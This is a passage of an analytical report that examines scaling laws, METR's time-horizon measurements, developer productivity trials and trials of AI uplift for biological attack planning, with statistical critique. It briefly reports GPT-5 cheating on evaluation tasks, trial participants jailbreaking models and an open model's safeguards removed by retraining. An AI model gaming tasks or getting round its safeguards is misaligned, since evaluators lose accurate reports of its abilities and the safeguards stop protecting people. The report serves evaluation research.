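Part of the disagreement arises because the standard fitting procedure often misses the best fit. But better fitting does not remove the problem. In a simulated example, two formulas whose errors were both within 1% of the smallest possible still differed by a factor of 75.

The loss curve gets very flat at high compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, going from 10^26 to 10^27 operations lowers the best possible loss only from 1.880 to 1.859. An error of 0.02 in the predicted loss, about 1%, therefore corresponds to a tenfold error in compute, which is as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds.

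This is compatible with the more reassuring result from Schaeffer and colleagues, because the two papers test different predictions. Researchers know fairly well how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text, though Besiroglu and colleagues could not rule out any ratio from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 operations. The amount of compute needed to reach a particular loss is much less certain.

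The legal thresholds are far beyond the original experiments. Chinchilla's parabola experiments used at most 3 × 10^21 operations per training run, and 10^25 is more than 3,000 times that. According to Li and colleagues, researchers have not agreed on how far anyone can safely extend a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues expected their own law to fail by about 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten, because two of their equations contradicted each other beyond that point. Developers have since trained much larger models and can fit their curves to those, but they seldom publish the data.

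### From loss to dangerous abilities

The basic finding still holds. Two teams using different text and training set-ups both found that loss falls smoothly as models, data and compute grow. The corrections changed the constants in the formulas and the best way to divide compute between model size and data, but none showed that extra compute had stopped helping. That is enough to justify using compute as a rough first filter.

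Scaling laws for loss do not establish that a particular dangerous ability appears at a particular amount of compute. Loss is an average over very varied text, little of which is about, say, growing a virus. A model could get much better at that subject while its average loss barely changed. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

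Gopher and Chinchilla show that compute and ability are only loosely connected. DeepMind trained them with about the same compute, but Gopher answered 60.0% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Chinchilla answered 67.6%. A panel of forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%. Gopher's score was below that forecast, while Chinchilla's was already above it. Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

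When an ability seems to appear also depends on how the test is scored. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the task about 11% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes the task about 35% of the time, and at 95%, about 60%. Progress that looks steady when each step is scored therefore looks quite sudden when only finished tasks are scored. Researchers still disagree about how many of the sudden jumps in published results come from the scoring method, and Li and colleagues call the forecasting of new abilities an open question.

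A more accurate scaling law would not settle that question, because models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in ability, as GPT-4o and o1 do.

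## The trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

Since models with the same loss can differ so much in ability, evaluators also test models on real tasks. METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, comes from such tests. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person, and models usually finish several times faster. The horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long it can work unattended.

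### How METR calculates a time horizon

The method starts with a set of tasks and the time each takes a person. For most of 2026 METR used 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people between one second and about 30 hours, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times are professionals with about five years' experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at Berkeley, reports that METR has no valid human time for 29% of the tasks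 and uses an expert's estimate instead.

Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. Its curve gives a 98% chance on a one-minute task, 80% on a task of about 70 minutes, and 37% on one of 30 hours.

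A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may succeed every time at some tasks of that length and fail every time at others. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and gives mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space, and fits a straight line. METR does not use the release dates to calculate the horizons, so the calculation does not assume that newer models have longer horizons.

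### Who relies on it

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for non-specialists, calls METR's chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. That report says agents can reliably finish some half-hour programming tasks. This probably refers to the 80% horizon, because the best 50% horizon at the time was nearly five hours. A briefing could have correctly given a minister either figure. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

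Companies have used task length in their own rules, though not always METR's measure of it. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, which predates METR's chart, set a checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. METR also evaluates models for developers before release. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes such an evaluation of GPT-5 that examined the risk of catastrophic loss of control and found many cases of the model cheating on tasks.

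By late 2026, the time horizon was no longer the main evidence in these evaluations. For the official safety document on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic and on a test of how well the model could speed up the training of a small language model. METR was not paid for this work. It wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

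### From seven months to 3.6

The estimate that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, doubles every seven months dates from March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months. By then, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 a year at the older rate and ten at the newer one.

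Much of the apparent twofold speedup in progress depends on which years the trend line covers. METR (2026) published the figures below in January with version 1.1 of its task suite. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
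| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much faster than the trend since 2019 but slower than the January estimate for models since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) both wrongly say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, when METR had reported seven. Faisal also repeats a report that models can now finish tasks that take a person a working week. But the 27-hour figure is about two thirds of a 40-hour week, and a model fails half the time on tasks of that length.

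A rough check supports the recent rate. The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, although the two measurements used different tasks.

Version 1.1 also shows how much the choice of tasks matters. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could cheat. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models made the trend line since 2023 steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which means that growth is about 26% faster. METR described progress as 20% more rapid, but 20% is roughly the reduction in the doubling time.

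Other tests give some support for rapid growth. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the method to a different set of machine learning problems and found that a single exponential curve fitted the results from June 2023 to February 2026 well. Its human times are estimates by language models, though, with no real measurements to check them against. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, which makes these fields good targets for reinforcement learning, and other abilities may not have sped up in the same way.

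### How uncertain a single horizon is

METR's December 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom. That is about three and a half doublings, or about 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. In a note for METR on the original paper's limitations, one of the paper's main authors had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little sense in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

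The interval was wide partly because METR had only 14 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. Version 1.1 raised that number to 31 and gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a narrower interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. However, METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. The program had used regularisation, in this case a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve too shallow. Flattening a curve pivots it around the middle of the data. A strong model passes most tasks, so its 50% point is towards the long end, and the pivot moves that point to even longer tasks. For a weak model, the pivot moves the point to even shorter tasks. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The error had also made growth look slightly faster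 than it was, because it widened the gap between the horizons of weak and strong models.

Later that month, METR published a note on how other reasonable choices would have changed the results. It focuses on Opus 4.6, which was then the strongest model measured and the one most sensitive to such choices.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (after the correction) | 11 h 59 min |
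| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is the strangest, because a model that never failed an easy task would be better than Opus 4.6, yet its horizon would be three hours shorter. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model occasionally fails one, the fitting program flattens the whole curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and the horizon shorter.

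The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out a few public research problems. Opus 4.6 always solved one of them, which Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the drop simply reflects how much weight a few tasks carry.

The adjustment for errors in the human times is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be too high. METR could only estimate the effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating backwards. It could not rule out a reduction in the horizons of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

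Most of these changes reduce the horizon, which suggests that the published figures for the strongest models in early 2026 were too high. The figures in the table are still within the confidence interval, but that interval is very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lowest figure in the table is only just inside it.

The underlying problem was that the best models had begun to pass nearly every task in the suite, and none was longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks behind the November figures were meant to fix this, but timing people on long tasks is slow. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

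### Criticism of the human times

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticises the human completion times and the realism of the tasks. METR had already conceded parts of this criticism in its documents, but it disputes how much follows from it.

The people METR times are new to each problem, whereas most professionals know the code they work on. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert in their everyday job, which would make the horizons too high for such experts. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Some other choices make the horizons too low. METR leaves out failed human attempts because it says people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if somebody gives up after six hours, the task may well take longer than that, and including such attempts would raise the human times. Using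 an ordinary average would also raise them, by about 25%.

METR's main defence is that such errors hardly affect the doubling time. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the times would halve every horizon and lower the trend line without changing its slope. The longest tasks also take about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so moderate errors are small compared with the trend.

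*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this defence from outside METR, using code written almost entirely by AI to analyse METR's public data. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is only one forum post, but its result agrees with METR's own, and anyone can re-run the analysis.

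The defence fails if the errors grow with the length of the task. Suppose METR's times were right for one-hour tasks but double what they should be for the longest ones. The best horizon would then have risen from one hour to 13.5 hours, instead of 27, between March 2025 and November 2026, and the doubling time would be 5.3 months instead of 4.2. This is a real possibility, because most of the long tasks in version 1.1 had estimated times. According to the note for METR, a colleague, Tom Cunningham, pointed out that such an error could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a related problem, that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

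### What a doubling is worth

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, shared by 26 models, and found that difficulty barely increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

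Their version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they tried. It substantially changed the horizons of several older models, sometimes moving them outside METR's confidence intervals. They did not challenge the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's overall ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates almost matched the points on METR's chart. The straight line therefore seems to reflect a real property of the models, even where "minutes of human work" describes that property poorly.

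In another statistical reanalysis from 2026, Jonas Moss estimated the difficulty of the tasks and the growth in the models' abilities together, and found that several growth curves fit the data about equally well. Some of these curves bend upwards, so they give very different forecasts even though they fit past years about as well as the others. METR's March 2025 paper had found that an exponential curve fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but many other curves remain possible.

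### Developers who were slower with AI

A benchmark cannot show how much AI helps people with their own work, so METR also ran a randomised trial. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

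At the time, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and many people would have assumed that they could save an expert some time. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The benchmark tasks are self-contained, and a program checks the answers. The developers were working on large projects, and the AI lacked their knowledge of the projects' standards, so they had to read, correct and often discard what it produced.

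The trial is good evidence against trusting developers' estimates of their own productivity, but it is weak evidence about AI today because it covered 16 people using the tools of early 2025. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant. Many developers had also held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably removed the tasks where AI helped most. METR therefore considered the results unreliable and decided to change the design. METR (2026) has since explored other ways to measure time savings, such as automatically analysing the records of coding agents.

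One new design avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 for eight hours of active work on making the same training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot covers one task, of the kind that is easy to score, and compares two models rather than AI with no AI, but it suggests that newer models save people time on at least some research work.

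### Work that is harder to score

Horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. According to METR, they are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. The method sometimes fails altogether. When OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether a model would succeed.

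The November report describes tests of models on some research tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met its standard for an employee.

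*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes this point most forcefully, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. It compares an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 with real research work at the two companies, where its ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, well over a hundred times shorter.

The comparison exaggerates METR's side. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from scores on Epoch's capability index, and two months later METR measured about 27 hours for public models at *50%* success. An 80% horizon is much shorter. If the ratio between the two were the same as for Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours, roughly 13 times OpenAI's figure. When Naam compares the same models, the gap is 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. All of these gaps are too large to treat METR's horizon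 as the length of job a company can hand over to an AI.

METR does not recommend reading it that way. It notes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more. It also notes that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, which is more tasks than its whole suite contains. METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

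Naam's other claim, which matters more for the trend, is that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. METR had earlier found similar exponential trends at different levels across several fields, which would mean that messy work lags behind but improves just as quickly. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether it does, but more data of this kind could.

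### Extending the line

For checkable software tasks, the slope of the trend is the most reliable part of METR's work. Growth remained rapid and exponential in every reanalysis that changed the horizons, and a policymaker can reasonably assume a doubling time of three to seven months. The horizons themselves are much less certain. Those for the strongest models could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and horizons depend heavily on the kind of work.

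An error in the starting level affects a forecast less than an error in the doubling time. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2027. If it started at 13.5 hours, it would get there 3.6 months later. If it started at 27 hours but doubled every seven months, it would get there in the middle of 2028, and it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in mid-2030 instead of autumn 2028. METR's original extrapolation put the one-month horizon in 2030.

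Reacting to a single new measurement can also mislead. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon was then measured at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra, who had joined METR, thought the forecast was much too conservative. The 27 hours METR reported in November is close to the original forecast, although it comes from a new set of tasks and covers only public models.

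Forecasts that assume the doublings will get faster are much less stable. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one parameter controls how much harder each doubling is than the last. According to METR, there is little data on this parameter, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates programming from 2028 to 2050. The group's own forecasts also moved quickly, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In August its most bullish member gave even odds that AI would be able to replace all of a company's human researchers before 2029. By November every forecaster in the group expected this in 2027. The largest reason for the change was METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model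 had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the forecasters infer from that estimate.

Even a correct projection would be hard to interpret. All of METR's original tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. If a model reached a three-year horizon, nobody could tell from these tasks whether it could do a three-year job alone or only with the regular feedback a manager gives an employee.

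## The first trials of whether AI helps people plan biological attacks

Time horizons measure what a model can do by itself, but the biological danger that worries AI companies and governments depends on what a model adds to a person's abilities. Someone who could have found the same information with a search engine gains little from a chatbot. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order defined dangerous models partly by whether they made it easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon, though the evidence at the time was not enough to tell whether any model did.

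### Demonstrations without a control group

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), Soice, Rocha and colleagues describe a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how a non-expert might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots gave advice on several steps. Later that year, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues tested an open model from Meta, which anyone can download and alter. The original version usually refused malicious requests, but a version retrained to remove its safeguards gave some participants most of the information they had been told to look for.

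Both exercises showed that models would answer, and the second showed that the safeguards on an open model are easy to remove. But neither had a control group attempting the same thing with only the internet, so neither could show that the models made anyone more dangerous. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) makes this criticism of the early work in general, including expert tests of the company's own GPT-4, and names only one earlier study that made the comparison.

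That study came from RAND, an American policy research institute. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023), a preliminary report, found that models could produce worrying text but left the text's practical effect to future research.

### RAND's red teams

The final report, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, has the same main title and appeared in January 2024. RAND formed twelve teams of three researchers, and each team played attackers in one of four invented scenarios, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, another had the internet and a language model that the report calls LLM A, and the third had the internet and a second model, LLM B. Each team had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

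Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored alone, then again after a two-day discussion. The final "viability" score is the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational scores, which penalises plans that are weak on one side. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3.0, while a plan that scores 5 on one and 1 on the other gets 2.2.

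| Scenario | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points below the teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The experts rated none of the plans satisfactory.

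RAND published every team's score, so readers can calculate how precise the result is. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model runs from about −1.25 to +0.80 points. Teams without AI averaged 3.52 points, so the data are compatible with a model making plans anywhere from a third worse to nearly a quarter better.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small. They say it could have detected a difference of about 1 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. Both statements are optimistic. Given the spread of these scores, a true difference of 1 point would have produced a statistically significant result only about half the time. With ten times as many teams, a difference of 0.22 would still have a p-value of about 0.12. Reaching the 5% level would take about 16 times as many teams.

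The report concludes that planning a biological attack was "beyond the capability frontier" of the models available in summer 2023. The scores alone cannot support that, and the report also says that its results could not disprove the existence of risk. Its better evidence is the record of the teams' conversations, in which the researchers found no information that gave the teams with a model a meaningful advantage. But those teams used models with their safeguards on. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web, so the trial partly measured how well the safeguards worked in 2023 rather than what the models knew.

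The choice of people seems to have mattered more than access to a model. RAND added three teams with access to a model to the third scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the three lowest of the fifteen. The third team was skilled at jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and scored 5.24, the highest of all. The researchers attributed that score to careful reading of the academic literature rather than to the model. The score was also inflated, because only four experts marked the plan and it did not go through the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it behind the best of the original twelve.

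Outsiders can see the scores and some excerpts from the conversations, but not the plans or the names of the models. Without the names, nobody can repeat the trial with the same models, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with the same scenarios. Outsiders can check the arithmetic. For example, the report gives 0.0001% as the share of recorded terrorist attacks that used a biological weapon (36 out of 209,706). The correct figure is about 0.017%, but the error doesn't affect the trial.

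### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI published its own trial at the end of the same month. It recruited 50 biology experts, who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on the same five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours.

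The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and marked the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model. On accuracy, the main measure, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. On completeness, or whether an answer included the necessary details, the gains were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. GPT-4 did not save time or make the answers more innovative. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

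The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so their gains in accuracy are not a fair comparison of the two groups. The experts had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students had the public version, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get around its safeguards. The larger gain could therefore come from the experts' knowledge, the different model, or both. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended.

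Internet forum posts soon turned "not significant" into "no effect", under the titles *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* and *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. Neither trial found that the effect was zero. The person who posted the RAND result did so partly because they had passed on the earlier alarming claims and thought, reasonably, that a negative result deserved the same attention. A reader of the second post pointed out that, with only the internet, the experts did not seem to do notably better than the students, so it is unclear how well the tasks measured expertise.

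### The dispute over the significance test

OpenAI's verdict depended on a statistical correction for multiple comparisons. The company wrote in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would have required no correction. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *When looked at carefully*, a February 2024 newsletter article, that this footnote reversed the study's message.

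OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests. This is a sensible precaution when an analyst runs many tests and reports whichever one succeeds. With twenty tests, each must reach 0.25%, which keeps the chance of one or more false alarms below 5%. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, making 50 comparisons. The company does not state the significance level it used, but if it corrected for all 50, each comparison had to reach 0.1%.

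Correcting for many tests can hide a consistent effect. Suppose 25 people with AI beat 25 people without it by the same margin on each of five tasks, and each result has a p-value of 3%. Each result would be significant on its own, but after correcting for 50 tests, the analyst would report no significant effect on any task.

The analyst could instead give each person one score, the average over the five tasks. Good and bad luck on individual tasks partly cancel out, so the averages vary less between people than the separate scores do, while the gap between the groups stays the same. If people's scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the p-value for the average is about 0.8%. The Bonferroni method tests each result separately, so it doesn't account for all five differences being in the same direction.

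The correction also makes a small trial much less likely to detect a real effect. With 25 people in each group, OpenAI had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations on a single uncorrected test. After correcting for 50 tests, the effect would have to be over 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. OpenAI warned that its trial could detect only very large effects, and that in this field missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm.

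Marcus was right about the main point. The trial was designed to find out whether GPT-4 makes people better at these tasks, and total accuracy is the obvious way to measure that. The result should have been reported as modest evidence that GPT-4 helped, at least for the experts with the unrestricted version.

Some of Marcus's supporting arguments are weaker. The experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and Marcus compares this to five coin flips all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But coin flips are independent, and the same 50 people did all five tasks, so if chance put a few unusually able people in the GPT-4 group, they would raise its score on every task. Marcus also points out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, against one of the 25 without it. Under a standard exact test, a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour would occur by chance about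 17% of the time, and this was one of ten such comparisons.

Choosing total accuracy after seeing the results is also a problem, because by then it is known to give the more alarming answer. Preregistering one main test would have prevented the argument. Marcus asked for a larger trial of experts with a single preregistered test.

OpenAI kept the tasks and the marking scheme private because publishing them could help an attacker, but said raw data would be available in the appendix. Marcus based his argument on the published charts and the footnote. Nobody seems to have published a full reanalysis or repeated the trial. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which worked with OpenAI on a follow-up, the earlier experiments had covered only written tasks.

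### Anthropic's ratio

In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reported the ratio as 2.53, a difference so large that any correction was unlikely to hide it. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, hired through two contractors, who had up to two days to write a plan. Unlike RAND, Anthropic used a model with its safeguards removed. Every plan in both groups still contained at least one critical failure.

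A ratio is very sensitive to errors in a small control score. Both averages had a margin of ±13 points, which is about half of the control group's 25% but only a fifth of the AI group's 63%. If only the AI score moves by 13 points in either direction, the ratio ranges from 2.0 to 3.0. If only the control score moves, the ratio ranges from 1.7 (63 divided by 38) to 5.3 (63 divided by 12).

The ratio's overall uncertainty depends on what the undefined ±13 means. The table below uses Fieller's method, a standard technique for ratios, to give approximate 95% intervals under the three usual meanings.

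| If ±13 is | Gap between the groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The spread between participants (standard deviation), with nine in each group | 26 to 50 points | 1.8 to 4 |
| A 95% confidence interval | 20 to 56 points | 1.6 to 5 |
| The standard error of each average | 2 to 74 points | 1 upwards, with no upper limit |

On either of the first two readings, Opus 4 clearly helped people write better plans. The size of the ratio is much less certain, and both intervals include 2.8, Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk. If the control group had scored 22.5% and the AI group's score had stayed the same, the ratio would have reached 2.8. The control group had nine people, so one of them scoring 23 points lower could have made that difference.

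A different problem with the upper limit is that it may have been impossible to reach. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would mean significant additional risk. Ho and Berg noticed that five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%. Even a perfect plan from every participant would have given a ratio of only 4. If raw uplift means the gap between the groups, that limit was also impossible to reach, because 25 plus 80 is 105. A perfect score would have exactly met both limits if the control group had scored 20%. That may be how Anthropic arrived at them, but the company has not said.

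A company can avoid most of these difficulties by reporting the gap in points, with its interval, next to the ratio. The gap remains stable when the control group does badly. Readers still can't tell from it whether 63% is a dangerous score, because that depends on a marking scheme the public has not seen.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk* (2025) calls the result an important update to RAND's and attributes the change to better models. Better models probably explain part of the change, but the trials also differed in their participants, the time allowed and the marking. The most important difference may be that Anthropic had removed the safeguards that frustrated RAND's teams. To isolate the effect of better models, Anthropic would have had to give some participants a 2023 model. The article also mentions an eight-person laboratory pilot that found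 no sign of uplift.

### How much the decision rested on the figure

Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that includes automatic filters for dangerous biological requests and tighter security against theft of the model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to give its next most advanced model these protections whether or not tests had shown that it needed them. It wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary and to start improving them in use. The timing of this decision suggests that the ratio of 2.53 was not the main reason for the safeguards.

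An earlier round of these trials contributed to that expectation. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports some uplift for novices, although no participant produced a convincing plan without critical failures. It also says there is a substantial probability that the next model would need ASL-3.

The trial's result of 2.53 was below its limit of 2.8, so its rule, taken literally, favoured the ordinary safeguards. But Anthropic's policy requires the stricter safeguards unless the company can show that a model is far enough below the danger level, so a result this close to the limit supported using them. Under a policy that required proof of danger first, the same data could have justified doing nothing. Readers who concluded from the RAND and OpenAI trials that there was no effect were, in practice, requiring proof of danger first.

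Other tests gave mixed evidence. On one set of automated virology tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score above 80% would count as evidence that a model needed ASL-3. Opus 4 scored 83%, so it passed this threshold, though it had not passed the one for the uplift ratio. On a second set it scored 72%, between the two limits. It beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the 27 that would have caused concern. Outside testers reported that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

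The figure for Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released at the same time, may have mattered more, because Anthropic used it to support keeping the ordinary safeguards. Sonnet 4's ratio was 1.70, with a range of roughly 1.0 to 3.5 if the margins are 95% confidence intervals, and that range also includes 2.8. The version Anthropic tested was also an earlier and probably weaker one. Its case for treating Sonnet 4 differently therefore depended heavily on the other tests, where Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks and raised little concern among the expert testers.

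Ho and Berg concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, even though they did not think the tests gave strong evidence that AI could help amateurs build biological weapons. Their conclusion is reasonable for a precaution the company could reverse. They also argued that outsiders have to take most of these results on trust, and that companies have an incentive to test too little or to report less danger than they find.

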